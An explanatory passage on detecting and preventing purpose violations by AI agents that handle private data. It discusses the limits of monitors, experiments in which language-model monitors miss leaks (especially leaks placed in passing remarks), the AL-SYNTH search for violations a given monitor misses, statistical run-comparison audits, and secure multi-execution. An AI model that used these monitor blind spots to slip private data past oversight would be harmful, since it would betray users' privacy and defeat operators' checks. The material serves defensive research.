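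Xu's models did badly even when a perfect score was possible. When the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every leak without false alarms, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence telling the models to check the type raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. Some leaks that look like evidence for the theorem may therefore be ordinary mistakes by monitors that weren't told what to check.

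An operator can also choose to accept false alarms. Ray shows that for a single decision with fixed information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions, which no combination of monitors can reduce. At one extreme, the operator could block every disclosure after the agent has read unauthorised data. That would stop all such violations, but the scheduling assistant would have to stop work as soon as it opened the calendar. More realistically, the operator would send suspicious cases to a person, but a person who saw only one run would have the same trouble as the monitor.

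### Small models and invented tasks

Pandey and colleagues found the scheduling pair with a program called AL-SYNTH. It takes a policy and a formal model of an agent's tools, then searches for the shortest violation that a particular monitor would miss. To find purpose violations, it runs two copies of the model and looks for a case where the requests and authorised views match but the disclosures differ. It uses a logic solver and no language model.

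In a check on some very small models, AL-SYNTH gave the same results as listing every possible run. This is good evidence that the program works as intended, but not that the small models resemble a company's systems. The tasks in the other experiments were also artificial.

The theorem still holds, because its proof makes no assumptions about particular tools, but these limitations leave its practical importance uncertain. Pandey and colleagues haven't measured how often agents let unauthorised data affect their choices during realistic work, and the one careful audit they report found no case of this.

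### Agents that vary by themselves

A language model often gives different answers to the same input, because software picks each token partly at random. The scheduling assistant might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another, even if the calendar hasn't changed. Under the strict rule, this harmless variation counts as a violation. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes the same problem for ordinary programs. A version of noninterference that allows harmless variation is no longer a $k$-safety property for any $k$, so no fixed number of runs is always enough to prove a violation.

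For agents, Pandey and colleagues propose that once the request and authorised view are fixed, the probability of each disclosure must not depend on the rest of the private data. The assistant may choose between free slots at random, as long as an interview doesn't change the odds of picking each one.

Comparing runs can then provide only statistical evidence. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about confidentiality. Xu calculates that the number of runs an auditor needs to detect a shift of $\varepsilon$ in the probabilities grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If an interview made the assistant 10 percentage points more likely to choose slot 11, the auditor would need on the order of 100 runs with the interview and 100 without. A one-point shift would require on the order of 10,000 of each.

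Detecting large effects takes far fewer runs. In Xu's experiment, a leaking service always gave the other customer's value, so the monitor could ignore the wording and compare only the value across runs. Its balanced accuracy was 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

The monitor works well only if its designer knows where leaks can appear. When leaks could also appear in a passing remark, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of the leaks in the remark. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of them but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because wording varies so much. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects both the false-alarm rate and the meaning of the rule.

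An auditor also has to set up the second run deliberately. Two real weeks in a calendar rarely have the same free slots, so the auditor can't just search old logs for matching pairs. The shop could copy its data, delete the complaints from the copy, and have the marketing agent prepare the discount list from each version without sending anything. Repeating this several times would show whether the complaints affect who gets an offer. This would be a sensible occasional audit, but expensive to run before every email.

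### Producing each disclosure from the authorised view

Pandey et al. also describe how software can prevent the violation without detecting it, by producing each disclosure from the authorised view alone. An ordinary program reduces the calendar to free and busy slots, and the model that writes to the colleagues receives only those, so the reason for a busy slot can't affect the offer.

This adapts a technique from Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. They run a program once for each security level. With two levels, public and secret, it works like this:

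- The public run receives the public inputs, with blanks or default values in place of the secret ones. Only this run can produce public output.
- The secret run receives all the inputs but can produce only secret output.

For the scheduling assistant, the run without access to the reasons would write to the colleagues. A run with access to the whole calendar could still remind the user to prepare for her interview, as long as only she saw the reminder. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the technique to allow authorised releases of secret data. The assistant needs this because the free and busy slots it shares come from a private calendar.

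Devriese and Piessens proved their guarantee for a simple language without randomness. They expected the idea to work for randomized programs too, since a run can't leak data it never received, but they left the formal proof for later. If a program would have leaked data, secure multi-execution changes its behaviour instead of raising an alarm. The theorem applies only to detection, so it doesn't cover secure multi-execution.

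The obvious drawback is the overhead of the extra run. When Devriese and Piessens tested a web browser's JavaScript engine with two levels, running both copies in parallel increased the time on standard benchmarks by 2% to 25% and memory use by 50% to 100%. Running them one after the other at least doubled the time. For an agent, a second run would also mean paying for more model calls.

Adding levels increases the computation required. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) proves that the time an enforcement method needs grows exponentially with the number of parties whose data it separates, if the method treats the program as a black box, guarantees noninterference and leaves compliant programs unchanged. If labels were sets of purposes, ten purposes could form 1,024 labels. Most agents would need far fewer runs, because only the levels at which they read or send data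 matter, but a general assistant with many purposes could still need many.

Researchers have built agents that work in a similar way. *AirGapAgent* (2024) filters a user's data before a conversation with an outside party, so the agent that talks to the outsider has only what the task seems to need. It scored about 90% on both usefulness and privacy, though language models labeled what counted as private. In *Minim* (2026), a remote agent receives the screen's contents only after software on the user's computer has removed sensitive details the task doesn't need. If the task is to reply to an email, for example, the software can hide a notification containing a login code.

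These filters are weaker than a fixed rule that reduces a calendar to free and busy slots. They select what each task needs, and if a model makes that selection after reading the private data, the data can affect what gets through. The selection could then reveal private information, much as the scheduling assistant's choice of slot did. A fixed rule avoids this, but somebody has to write one for each purpose.

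Withholding data also prevents its helpful uses. An assistant that knew about the interview might avoid scheduling a meeting straight afterwards. If the shop's marketing run never receives complaints, it can't use them to choose who gets an offer, but it also can't use them to avoid sending a discount code to someone whose parcel is still missing. The shop could add a "do not contact" flag to the authorised view, but the flag would come from the complaints, so somebody would have to decide that marketing may use it.
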